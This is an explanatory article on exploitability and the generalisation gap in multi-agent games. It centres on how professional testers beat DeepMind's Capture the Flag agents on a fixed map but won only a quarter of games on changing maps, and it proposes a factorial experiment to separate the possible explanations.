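# Human players as a test of exploitable policies and generalisation in multi-agent games

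## What are exploitability and the generalisation gap?

Exploitability and the generalisation gap measure how well a game-playing program performs outside the conditions in which it learned. Exploitability is the amount an ideal opponent could win from the program. The generalisation gap is the drop in the program's results when conditions differ from those of its training. Both measures apply to multi-agent games, such as chess, poker and team shooting games, in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Programs now beat almost everyone at many of these games, but they can still have habits that an attentive person can exploit. Some researchers therefore ask skilled players to look for such habits.

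### Policies and how they train

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. The rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that lead to higher scores more likely. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes policies of this kind that were trained at DeepMind to play Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags. The network receives an 84-by-84-pixel image and the game's points, and picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging.

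In self-play, an agent learns by playing with and against copies or earlier versions of itself. This gives it unlimited practice at the right level, but exposes it only to the kinds of play that those copies produce. If a habit doesn't hurt the agent's results in these games, training does nothing to remove it.

One remedy is to train a population of agents together. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30, filled each game with agents of similar skill, and occasionally let weaker agents copy stronger ones. Each agent plays with and against a wider range of others this way, though they all come from the same training process.

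A policy is frozen once training stops and the network's weights no longer change. It can still be unpredictable, since many networks output probabilities from which the program samples an action. If the network has a memory, the policy can also react to earlier events in the same game. But it does not learn from one game to the next as people do, so a tester who loses can come back with a new plan and play against the same policy.

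### Exploitability

Exploitability has its cleanest definition in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. If both sides play perfectly, each has a fixed expected score, which game theorists call the value of the game. A best response to a policy is the strategy that scores highest against that one policy. Then:

exploitability of a policy = expected score of the best response against it − value of the game

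Both terms on the right are scores for the best responder's side. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the same quantity from the policy's side, as the value of the game minus the policy's score against its worst-case opponent. When the two sides have different roles, researchers commonly average over the roles, as *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. If a policy has an exploitability of zero, no opponent can score more against it than against perfect play.

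In rock-paper-scissors, the value of the game is 0 if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a bot plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds, ties 30% and loses 30%, averaging 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Paper is the best response, and the bot's exploitability is 0.1.

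Against a player who picks at random, the bot breaks even on average, because a win, a loss and a draw are equally likely. The results would not reveal its bias towards rock, even against a thousand such players. Good results against ordinary opponents can hide a weakness in the same way, because the weakness lowers the score only when opponents shift towards moves that exploit it.

Perfect play does not expose the weakness either. The perfect strategy in this game is to choose evenly at random, and Timbers and colleagues point out that it only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. They found a milder version of the problem in Leduc poker, a toy poker game with six cards. A nearly unexploitable program won 0.72 points a game against an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm, only about 30% of what a best response would have won. The trained agent's exploitability,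 calculated exactly and summed over both seats, was 4.78, slightly higher than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random.

Head-to-head results can also be circular, which makes rankings based on them depend on who is playing. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, trained agents for competitive Pokémon, a battle game in which each player brings a team of six creatures. One agent beat a second by 83 games to 17, the second beat a third by the same margin, and the third beat the first by 62 to 38. Which of the three looks strongest depends on the other agents in the tournament. Exploitability avoids this problem because it is defined by the opponent that does best against the agent.

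Exploitability is a poor measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better at chess. The difference is how hard it is to find a way to beat them. They therefore suggest looking at how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the policy. The equivalent for human players is how long they take to learn to exploit it, which deserves to be reported alongside any win rate.

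Exact exploitability also can't be computed for most games that people care about, because the standard calculation covers the whole tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has around 10^160. For large games, researchers instead use people or a trained adversary, which is an agent trained only to beat one frozen policy. Because the policy is frozen, finding a way to beat it is a single-player problem in which the policy is part of the environment.

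### Opponents who work as a team

With more than two players, the usual measure adds up what each player could gain by switching strategy alone. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) calls this total NashConv. It can miss the main danger in a team game. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two teammates may profit by switching together when neither would profit by switching alone.

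One example is a small signalling game. A sender sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and publicly announces a bit. The sender's partner and an opponent then each guess the secret bit. The team wins only if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong.

Suppose the opponent is a frozen policy that always believes the announcement. The team starts out honest, so the sender tells the truth and the partner believes it. Everybody guesses correctly and the team loses every round. If only the sender starts to lie, or only the partner starts to reverse the announcement, the partner guesses wrong and the team still loses. If both switch, the partner is always right, the opponent is always wrong, and the team wins every round. Testing this opponent by changing one teammate at a time would therefore reveal no weakness.

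Carminati and colleagues analyse the harder case, in which the opponent also plays as well as possible. Teammates who choose independently can guarantee an average of only −1/2, or one win in every four rounds. If they secretly flip a coin beforehand, and lie and reverse together whenever it lands tails, the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and the average rises to 0.

The best response to a frozen team may be a joint plan for two people, so a team's exploitability depends on whether its opponents must act independently, can agree on a plan before the game, or can talk while they play. With enough communication a team can coordinate all its actions, and *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) observes that its guaranteed payoff then equals the value of the game with the team treated as a single player. Results from testers who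 could talk throughout, as in DeepMind's Capture the Flag study, are therefore not comparable with results from strangers who played in silence.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a policy's average score under training conditions minus its average score under conditions kept out of training. If an agent wins 80% of games on the maps it trained on and 70% on new ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the usual procedure with Procgen, a set of video games that generate their levels from numbered seeds. Researchers train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then score it on the full range of levels.

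A bad policy can have a small generalisation gap. An agent that acts at random will probably do equally badly in both conditions, so its gap will be about zero. The new conditions may also happen to be easier than the old ones, in which case the gap makes the agent seem to generalise better than it does. For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test score.

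In a multi-agent game, an agent can face a new environment, with a different map, lighting or physics. It can also face new co-players, such as opponents with an unfamiliar style or teammates who behave differently from its training partners. Kirk and colleagues restrict their survey to new environments. They grant that other players could be treated mathematically as part of the environment, but methods for coping with new players tend to be quite different. An agent may handle one kind of change well and the other badly. A match with new players on a new map combines both, so a poor result there does not show which change caused it.

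The more important difference is that the generalisation gap compares average scores over conditions that nobody chose to hurt the agent, while exploitability measures the worst case, against the opponent that hurts it most. The rock-heavy bot averages 0 against two different crowds of random players, so its gap between them is zero, but it still loses an average of 0.1 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper.

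Angliss and colleagues found that training Pokémon agents with more teams helped them generalise but did not make them measurably harder to exploit. An agent trained with 30 teams beat an agent trained with one team in 67% of games when both had to use unfamiliar teams, although the one-team agent won 92% of games with the one team that both knew. When the researchers trained a new adversary against each agent, each adversary ended up winning about 100% of its games.

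### Held-out maps and randomised maps

Two easily confused kinds of test use maps that are new to the agent. The first uses a held-out map, which the agent never saw in training. This map stays the same throughout the test, and people may play it many times. The second uses randomised maps. A generator makes a new one for every game, so neither side can study it in advance.

Held-out maps and randomised maps are easy to confuse because the same generator can produce both. In the Capture the Flag project, a program built a new map for every training game, and the researchers reserved some of its seeds for evaluation. Using one reserved seed all week gives a held-out map, while using a different one for each game gives randomised maps. The agent is equally unfamiliar with the layout in both cases, but people can learn the layout of a map they play all week.

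A test is zero-shot when the agent gets no practice in the new conditions beforehand. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as the normal situation for real problems, since deployment will always differ somewhat from training. On a held-out map, the frozen agent plays every game zero-shot, while its human opponents do so only in their first. They can learn the corridors, time the agent's routes and rehearse an ambush. Randomised maps remove that local knowledge, so people can use only what they have learned about the agent's general habits.

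The two tests therefore measure exploitability in two different games. A player who can prepare for a known map has every option an unprepared player has, and more. Averaged over many maps, a best response with preparation thus does at least as well as one without it. A single held-out map could still be unusually easy or hard for the agent, and it provides only one sample for estimating a generalisation gap.

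### Human probes

A human probe is a test in which people deliberately search for a repeatable way to beat a policy or make it fail. In an exhibition match, by contrast, people try to win, mostly with strategies they already know. Timbers and colleagues note that in large games researchers already use a policy's defeat by human players as a rough proxy for its exploitability.

A probe can only give a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response, by definition, scores at least as much as any strategy people find. If testers find a strategy that earns a true average of 0.05 points a round above the value of the game, exploitability is at least 0.05 and may be far higher. Yu and colleagues make the same point about trained adversaries, where how close the bound comes to the true figure depends on how well the adversary learned. With people, it depends on their skill, hours of practice,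 reflexes and ability to coordinate. If they find no exploit, the bound stays at zero.

Luck adds further uncertainty, since the bound depends on a strategy's true average and testers see only a finite number of games. Someone who always plays paper against the rock-heavy bot needs about 280 rounds before the expected lead is twice its standard deviation. A tester who mixes paper and rock evenly earns 0.05 a round on average, half of what always playing paper would earn. One who plays at random earns nothing on average, and could reasonably report after many rounds that the bot seems sound.

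## What happened when professional testers tried to beat the Capture the Flag agents?

In a tournament, 40 people with experience of first-person games played with and against DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, with no time to study them. Separately, two professional games testers spent hours looking for a way to beat one frozen pair of agents. They found a way when the map stayed the same, but not when it changed every game. Jaderberg and colleagues described both tests in a 2018 preprint, and *Science* published a later version of the paper in May 2019.

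### The game and its maps

The agents played a modified version of Quake III Arena, a 1999 first-person shooter. The game ran on a platform for training agents in 3D worlds, which Beattie, Leibo and colleagues introduced in *DeepMind Lab* (2016).

Each team has a base with a flag. To make a capture, a player must touch the opponents' flag, carry it home and touch their own flag, which must be at its base. Players can tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base at once if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but an opponent can pick it up and keep carrying it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

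The agents saw the game in first person, as people do. They received 15 small images a second and chose one action for each, or 4,500 decisions a game. They had no map and no way to send each other messages.

Every indoor training game took place on a new map. A program placed rooms of random size in a square 13 or 17 cells wide, filled the space between them with maze-like corridors and removed the dead ends. It then replaced half of the map with a rotated copy of the other half, so both teams had the same layout. Finally, it rotated the whole map at random so that agents could not find their way by looking at the sky.

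The outdoor maps were hilly landscapes with boulders and cacti. Jaderberg and colleagues generated 1,000 of them in advance and kept ten for evaluation, so outdoor layouts repeated during training. An agent that played 450,000 games outdoors, the usual length of training, would have met each layout about 450 times. Indoor layouts would rarely if ever repeat. The tournament used the larger indoor maps.

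### How the agents learned

A game involves thousands of decisions but has only one result, so rewarding an agent only for winning gives it very little information about which decisions helped. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a self-play agent on that reward, and it learned nothing. Quake III's own scoring gives more frequent feedback, such as six points for capturing a flag and two for tagging an opponent who is carrying one. A self-play agent trained on those points did learn, but its skill levelled off below that of strong human players.

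Each of the 30 agents in the main population had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or conceding a capture. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's network to collect more of these rewards, and a slower process selected the rewards by whether they led to wins. An agent that copied a stronger one took its network, reward table and learning settings, and the training program occasionally raised or lowered a copied value by 20% to try variants. DeepMind called the result the For The Win (FTW) agent.

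Early in training, the agents' rewards put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The agents often followed a teammate around midway through training, but this behaviour then mostly disappeared, and they defended their home base more towards the end.

The network also had a memory it could use during a game. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases on an indoor map, it mostly retrieved memories formed at those entrances, which probably helped it travel between the bases quickly. In a version of the game without opponents, two FTW agents captured 37 flags per match on maps they had never seen. Quake III's scripted bots captured 14, even though they could read the whole layout from the game engine.

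The agents trained for about 450,000 games, or a little over four years of continuous play. A chart in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own account of the work, shows the agents surpassing the average tournament participant after about 100,000 games and the strong participants after about 180,000.

### The tournament

The 40 participants came in five groups of eight. After an introduction to the rules, each person played two games against scripted bots of medium difficulty, then seven games in random teams of two. Their teammates and opponents could be other participants, FTW agents or a simpler version of the agent. The researchers did not tell participants which players were human, and participants could not talk to each other.

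On maps new to both sides, two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than two FTW agents, a difference of one flag for every 19 seconds of play. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had another agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a win probability of only 5%. That figure must come from very few wins, because forty people with seven games each could have played at most 280 games in such teams, and they spent many of their games in other line-ups.

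Other figures from the tournament make the gap look smaller. The Verge gave win probabilities of 74% for agent teams, 52% for strong human players and 43% for average ones, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind's AI Agents Exceed 'Human-Level' Gameplay In Quake III*. No human pair beat a pair of agents, so these figures presumably average over all the mixtures of teammates and opponents in the evaluation. The "strong" players were the best-performing fifth of the participants, or eight people, whom the researchers grouped together because each had played so few games.

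PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reports that pairs of one human and one agent captured more flags on average than pairs of humans. Surveyed participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. The rating may partly reflect skill, since a teammate who captures many flags is pleasant to have even if it pays little attention to its partner. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, doubted that the agents collaborated as humans do. As PBS summarised his view, each agent responds individually to the conditions it observes, while human players can check in with each other through messages or conversation. However, the human players in this tournament couldn't communicate in those ways.

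The tournament gave participants little chance to find a weakness. They played seven games with changing partners, against opponents they couldn't identify, and had no way to agree on a plan. They would almost certainly have missed a habit that takes ten games to notice and two people to exploit.

### The exploitation study

Jaderberg and colleagues ran the second study to see whether human ingenuity, adaptability and teamwork could produce a strategy that exploits the agents. They had two professional games testers play as a team against the same two FTW agents throughout. The testers could talk to each other as much as they liked.

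The testers first played on a single, particularly complex map that the researchers had held out of training. In exploratory games, they studied the routes the agents tended to take. They then drew their own maps and worked out how to capture flags while avoiding those routes, communicating precisely to coordinate their moves. After six hours of practice, they won consistently.

The rules of the game may explain why this worked. A team scores by getting a flag home, and tagging opponents only helps it do that. The agents were faster and more accurate than people at close range, so a tester who met one in a corridor would probably lose the flag. Testers who kept away from the usual routes could avoid many of these encounters and didn't need to match the agents' aim. Talking would have helped with timing, since one tester could tell the other where the agents were or whether their own flag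 was safe at its base.

The researchers then generated a new map for every game, as in training. The testers no longer found a strategy that won consistently. They won 25% of games, drew 6.3% and lost the remaining 68.7%.

Jaderberg and colleagues report in their main text that this result came after twelve hours of practice. The magazine IEEE Spectrum described this as the total, which would fit six hours on the fixed map followed by six on changing maps. The preprint does not give the split.

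Even with a new map every game, the testers did much better than the human pairs in the tournament, who never beat two agents. But unlike those pairs, the testers were professionals, could talk, and had hours to get used to the same opponents. The results do not show how much each advantage contributed. The comparison between the fixed map and the changing maps is easier to interpret, because the same two people played the same agents in both conditions.

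The published description of the study is one paragraph long. It gives no win rate for the fixed map, only the word "consistently", and no number of games for either condition, so the margin of error on the 25% is unknown. It also leaves out whether the complex map was indoor or outdoor and how the researchers chose it. A complex map may have more ways round the agents' usual routes than a simple one, in which case the testers' plan would have worked less well on a typical map.

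The study also involved only one pair of testers and one pair of agents. Other agents from the population might have favoured different routes, although those that had copied each other's networks probably shared many habits.

### How the two results reached the public

In the main text of the preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues report only the 25%. They report the win on the fixed map in the supplement, alongside the 25%.

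The *Science* version apparently kept this division. Philip Ross wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the six-hour win was not in the *Science* paper, but in a supplementary document available to the press. PC Gamer's *The AI that kicked ass at Quake 3 CTF* quotes the sentence about the twelve hours, which is almost unchanged from the preprint and still includes the 6.3% draw rate. The researchers wrote in the preprint that their training method "should be applicable" to a wide variety of multi-agent systems, but softened this to "could be applicable" in the published version that PC Gamer quotes.

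Most press reports repeated the 25% figure, including those from PC Gamer, NDTV, Game Developer and Business Insider (*Alphabet’s DeepMind AI can beat humans at multiplayer games*). PC Gamer did not mention the fixed-map win, and neither did DeepMind's own 2019 article. PBS did mention it, crediting IEEE Spectrum.

Within six hours, two people found a habit in the agents' play on one map that people could readily exploit. A reader told only that two professionals practised for twelve hours and won a quarter of their games could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the agents had no such habit.

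Some reports also mixed up the tests. Game Developer attributed the 16-flag margin to agents whose inputs were slowed to human levels, but that margin came from the 2018 preprint, where the agents had no added delay. It also wrote that a human with an agent as a teammate won roughly 5% more matches than humans alone, but 5% was the mixed team's total chance of winning.

### Who the testers were

Jaderberg and colleagues do not say who employed the two testers, but they thank Amir Sadik and Sarah York for taking part in the exploitation study. Sadik and York also co-wrote the 2016 paper by Beattie and colleagues on DeepMind Lab, the platform on which the agents trained, so they were almost certainly DeepMind staff who had worked on the software behind the game.

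The testers' background may have made this a stronger test. People who know how a game's engine and levels work can probably spot an agent's habits faster. Two outside players might have needed more than six hours to find the routes, or might have missed them.

Quake III's best competitive players would presumably have had better aim and movement than the professional testers, and more experience of planning as a team. They might have won more than a quarter of games on changing maps.

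DeepMind also chose the testers, the map and the length of practice. To its credit, it published a result unflattering to its agents, but no outside group took part in the test.

### Reaction time and accuracy

The agents reacted faster and tagged more accurately than humans, which could explain some of their wins. After an opponent came into view, FTW agents took 258 milliseconds on average to attempt a tag, while humans took 559. The agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for humans.

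Humans had some advantages too. They saw a sharper image, could turn and aim more finely, and received 60 images a second, compared with the agents' 15. This may be why they were better at tagging from a distance. Tags from more than five map units away made up 17% of human tags, but only 0.5% of the agents'.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much the agents depended on their aim by discarding some of their successful tags at random. With accuracy reduced to about 40%, slightly below the human level, a pair of agents still beat a pair of medium-difficulty bots in about 90% of games, down from nearly 100%. The researchers also slowed the agents down by discarding tag attempts. The win rate was unaffected when successful tags took up to 375 milliseconds on average, but it fell to 85% at 448 milliseconds.

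These tests suggest that the agents did not win by aim alone, but the opponents were scripted bots, and a handicapped agent that beats bots might still lose to people. Even at the slowest setting, the agents were faster than humans, who took 627 milliseconds on average to make a successful tag. Because the researchers did not retrain the agents, the results don't show how well an agent could play if it were trained under these limits from the start.

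DeepMind later trained new agents whose observations were delayed by 267 milliseconds, or four of the agents' time steps. If nothing else had changed, these agents would have taken about 525 milliseconds to attempt a tag, close to the human average of 559.

People still lost most of their games against the delayed agents. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the testers from the exploitation study won 30% of their games, strong players 21% and intermediate players 12%. The agents made about as many tags as humans but captured, picked up and recovered more flags, so their lead seems to have come mainly from movement and positioning.

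The testers' 30% against the delayed agents is slightly higher than their 25% against the original agents, but the difference can't safely be attributed to the delay. The 2019 article omits the number of games and whether the map changed between them, and the testers may also have improved with practice. For the same reasons, it is unclear whether the delayed agents had a weakness like the one the testers had found on the fixed map.

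### What DeepMind did next

DeepMind later trained agents for the full version of Quake III, with more gadgets, more game modes and maps by professional designers. In the 2019 article, Jaderberg and colleagues say only that these agents were starting to challenge the company's own researchers in test matches. They describe no new exploitation study, although players can learn professionally designed maps in advance.

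Population-based training then became part of AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. The company's interest has since shifted towards agents that follow spoken or written instructions in many different games. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a review of the company's 15 years of games research, does not mention Capture the Flag. It also announces work on EVE Online, a space game that thousands of people play in one shared world. The agents will start in an offline copy of the game, separate from live players.

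## What does changing the map every game show?

DeepMind's testers consistently beat the Capture the Flag agents on one fixed map, but won only a quarter of games when the map changed every game. The agents may have had a weakness specific to that map and no general one, but changing the map also made the testers' job harder. At least three explanations fit the result.

### Habits tied to one map

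The agents may have had habits that only mattered on the fixed map, where they preferred certain routes that don't exist anywhere else. If so, they may well have different weaknesses on other maps, but what a pair of testers learns on one map won't help them on the next.

The researchers kept this map out of training, so the agents can't have memorised these routes. The routes must have come from more general rules that the agents applied to whatever map they were on. One such rule might be to take the shortest way between the two bases. This rule could be a serious weakness on some maps and harmless on others. If a map has three corridors between the bases, an opponent who knows the rule can carry the flag home through one of the other two. If it has only one, knowing the rule is little help, because the opponent has no other way home.

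### People need repetition

The testers may have needed many games on one map to notice an agent's habit, plan around it and carry out the plan, even if the agents had the same habit on every map. In that case, the testers' win rate should rise with the number of games they play on a map. They should also learn a second map faster than the first, because they already know what to look for and only need to learn the layout.

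In rock-paper-scissors, people exploit an opponent's simple habits better than complex ones. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, analysed the results of 218 people who each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots. Each bot followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. People won 58% to 67% of rounds against the four bots with simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move, compared with 33% by chance. They won about 40% against two bots whose moves depended on the result of the previous round, and 34%, no better than chance, against the bot with the most complex rule.

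Someone who knew the rule could have won about 90% of rounds against any of the seven bots. The bots were therefore about equally exploitable, but people exploited some heavily and one not at all. When people gained an advantage over bots of this kind, it typically took tens of rounds to become visible, according to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*.

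A game of Capture the Flag takes five minutes, compared with seconds for a round of rock-paper-scissors, so the testers could have played at most 72 games in their six hours on the fixed map. They would have seen the agents travel between the bases many times in each game, but on changing maps they would have seen any one layout for only five minutes.

### The map was unlike the training maps

The fixed map was particularly complex, and may have differed so much from the training maps that the agents simply played worse on it. If so, the testers should have done better there from their first game, without studying anything. Other opponents should have done better there too.

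Studies of other agents suggest that an unfamiliar map can reduce performance anywhere from slightly to severely. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested an agent trained on only one map. Against one level of scripted opponent, it won 87% of games on that map, and 77% and 82% on two new ones. A drop of that size probably wouldn't make a pair of testers who lose most of their games win consistently.

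The damage was worse in *Beyond Specialization* (2026), which tested programs that steer towards a goal while avoiding collisions. One comparison used four kinds of map, and every program trained on only one kind failed on at least one of the others. A program trained in mazes moved at a speed suited to corridors and ended up circling the goal on other maps. These programs had no opponents, but an opponent could easily exploit a habit like that.

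Jaderberg and colleagues tested their agents on indoor maps up to 21 cells wide, larger than any in training, and concluded that the agents were robust to new maps. This is some evidence against the third explanation, but a map can be complex in ways other than size.

### Why the study can't separate the explanations

The fixed map was new to the agents and unusually complex, and the testers played it repeatedly. The changing maps came from the program that had made the training maps, and each was used for one game. The difference between the two results could be due to the fixed map's novelty, its complexity, the repeated play, or any combination of these.

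If the changing maps were indoor ones, their layouts were almost certainly new to the agents too, so newness alone wouldn't explain the difference. But the study included no fixed map that the agents had practised on, so it can't show whether practice would have removed the weakness or made it worse.

The testers played on the fixed map first, so they had already spent six hours with the same two agents when the maps began to change. They still won only a quarter of games, which suggests that much of what they had learned did not help on other maps. This could be because the agents' habits were tied to the fixed map. It could also be because the agents had the same habits everywhere, but people could only avoid their routes on a layout they knew well.

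People can carry some knowledge of an opponent into a new situation. In *Transfer of learned opponent models in repeated games*, participants played several games against the same computer opponent. They learned to exploit it and applied what they had learned to new games, although how well they did this depended on the opponent's sophistication. Changing the map therefore shouldn't stop testers from learning about an agent altogether, but it may slow them down a lot.

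The number of games is unreported, but a draw rate of 6.3% requires at least 16. Four wins and one draw in 16 games would match both published percentages. If the testers played only 16 games, their true win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much the need for repetition could matter. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that a team wins 25% of its games on a map it hasn't learned and 80% on a map it has, and that learning a map takes 20 games. If the team plays *n* games on each map, and *n* is at least 20, then:

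average win rate = (20 × 0.25 + (*n* − 20) × 0.80) / *n*

Over 60 games on one map, the team expects to win 5 of the first 20 and 32 of the remaining 40, or about 62% overall. If it plays 30 games on each of two maps, its expected win rate falls to about 43%. If the map changes every game, the team never learns any map and its win rate stays at 25%, although every map has a weakness that would let it win 80% of the time.

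Other kinds of agent would produce the same 25%. An agent might have one weakness that people can exploit on every map, but that takes them 100 games to find when the map keeps changing. The team would still win 25% of its first 60 games. It would also win 25% against an agent that had no particular weakness and was just the better player. The win rate over 60 games on changing maps therefore can't distinguish these agents.

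### What testers can find when the map keeps changing

When the map changes every game, human testers can find a weakness only if it holds across maps and they have enough time to discover it. If they find none, the agent may still have weaknesses specific to individual maps, or general ones that take longer to find. Changing the map tests the agent under more varied conditions, but it also makes the agent's weaknesses harder for people to find.

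Researchers estimating how exploitable a policy is may repeat the same situation instead of changing it. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes a program for Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game whose standard version always uses the same map of Europe. The researchers estimated the program's exploitability in two ways, one of which was to have expert players face six copies of it repeatedly.

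Some weaknesses hold across many situations. Researchers found one in strong Go programs that recurs in many different positions. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent example. In its game, two teams of five characters, each with its own abilities, fight on small maps with obstacles. The project's lead game developer played against the strongest learned policy once on each of three maps held out of training, and won all three games, by 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1.

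The policy's mistakes had little to do with the maps. Each character has a powerful ability that it can use only occasionally. The policy used 51% of these as soon as they became available, compared with 25% for the developer. One character can boost its own damage for a few turns. The policy activated this boost 16 times, never with an enemy in reach, while the developer activated it 15 times, 14 of them with an enemy in reach. The developer also combined the characters' abilities far more often than expected by chance, while the policy did not.

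The developer's three one-sided wins on three different maps suggest that people don't always need to repeat a map to beat a strong policy. But the developer had designed the game and may well have known the maps already. The developer also had no time limit on moves and controlled all five characters, while the policy chose each character's actions separately. Hawili and colleagues don't say that the developer was looking for habits to exploit, so the developer may have won simply by being much better at the game.

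The Capture the Flag testers had a harder task, since they had to act in real time against agents with faster reactions. The two professionals did not win consistently on changing maps, which is evidence that the agents had no general weakness obvious enough to find and exploit within hours. It is much weaker evidence about what the testers would have found with more time, or with several games on each map.

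### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A factorial design, which tests every combination of several factors, could separate the three explanations. The factors would be:

- whether the agents saw the map in training
- whether the map is ordinary or complex
- whether testers play one, ten or fifty games on each map

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions. The testers could play fifty games in each condition, either on fifty maps once each, on five maps ten times each, or on one map fifty times. The researchers should define complexity before the test starts, for example by counting the separate routes between the bases. After fifty games on one map, the testers would play a few more on a new map to see how much of what they had learned still worked.

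| Explanation | First game on a map | Fiftieth game on the same map | First games on the next map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits tied to one map | Testers usually lose | Testers usually win | They usually lose again and learn no faster |
| People need repetition | Testers usually lose | Testers usually win | They may lose at first, but learn faster |
| Map unlike the training maps | Testers do well if the map is complex and new to the agents | Little change | Depends on the new map |

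If the last explanation is right, the agents should also do better on complex maps they have trained on. If they instead develop fixed routines on familiar maps, people should find them easier to exploit there.

Testing factors in combination matters because one may have an effect only alongside another. For example, a complex map might give testers more ways round the agents' routes, even if the agents play as well there as anywhere else. Complexity would then make little difference in the first game but a large difference by the fiftieth. A study that varied complexity only in single games would miss this later effect.

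The ten-game condition matters because nobody knows how quickly people learn a map. In the model above, a team learns a map all at once after 20 games, so a team with ten games on each map would do no better than a team with one. If the team's win rate instead rose steadily from 25% to 80% over those 20 games, it would be winning about half the time by the tenth game.

At five minutes a game, 600 games would take 50 hours, or a little over four hours per condition. Fifty games per condition may be slightly too few, since DeepMind's testers had time for up to 72 before they were winning consistently. Each condition would also need several pairs of testers and several maps, so that one unusually skilled pair or odd map doesn't decide the result.

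If the same pair plays every condition in turn, it carries over what it has learned. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) dealt with a similar problem when it compared an agent with 100 people on 30 unfamiliar tasks in a 3D world. People can't forget a task and start afresh, so each participant attempted a given task under only one limit of one, two, three, five or eight tries. Their scores rose with the number of tries, as did the agent's.

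DeepMind could run much of this experiment without training new agents. It has outdoor maps that the agents trained on, others that it held back, and a program that could make more maps the agents haven't seen. MARL-BattleGrounds also has what the experiment needs, including 42 training maps, ten held-out maps and software that lets people play against the policies. However, each game against a person takes about an hour in MARL-BattleGrounds, so a tester would need about 50 hours to play 50 games on one map.

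An even easier check would be to play the agents against scripted bots thousands of times on each map before inviting any people. The Quake III bots get the layout directly from the game, so an unfamiliar map shouldn't affect them the way it might affect a learned policy. If the agents did much worse against these bots on the complex map, that would support the idea that the agents simply played badly there.

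The researchers could also tell some testers about the agents' habits before their first game. If these testers won straight away, that would suggest that finding the weakness is harder than using it. Cross and colleagues tried something similar with a program, built around a language model, that succeeded and failed against most of the same rock-paper-scissors bots as people did. When they described its opponent's rule to the program, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. Letting it generate more guesses had not solved the problem, because it rarely generated the right rule. If people are limited in the same way, a new idea about what to look for may help testers more than extra hours.

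### The case for changing maps

Changing the map every game has advantages. On a fixed map, an agent or a person can do well by memorising what works there, so a win may reflect knowledge of the map more than skill at the game.

The annual competition for programs that play microRTS, a small strategy game, publishes one ranking for maps listed in the rules and another for those maps together with hidden ones that entrants haven't seen, according to *microPhantom* (2020). *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) reports that the 2023 winner had used extra training to adapt to particular maps. Such training is much less useful on a hidden map. In 2024 a different program, TMA, came top of both rankings. The second ranking would be more informative if it covered only the hidden maps, since good results on the listed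 maps can make up for bad results on the hidden ones.

Random maps alone can't explain a result, though, because a generator can change the size, the number of routes and the distance between the bases all at once, and a loss doesn't show which change mattered. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks for generalisation shouldn't rely purely on generated content.

A test can also fall between the two extremes. In the third season of Lux AI, a programming competition, two teams of spaceships play a series of matches in which some of the game's settings are hidden. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes how a good player explores in the early matches and uses what it learned in the later ones. Human testers could play in the same format, with a new map for each series, so that they would have time to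 learn the map but couldn't prepare for it in advance.

Results on new maps are also more relevant when an agent will be used in situations that rarely repeat. In IEEE Spectrum, Philip Ross accepted that people could still beat the agents in a well-studied set-piece battle, but pointed out that real life rarely offers one. He gave the example of Robert E. Lee, who fought the Battle of Gettysburg only once. New maps are the better test for such an agent only if its opponents can't practise against a copy of it.

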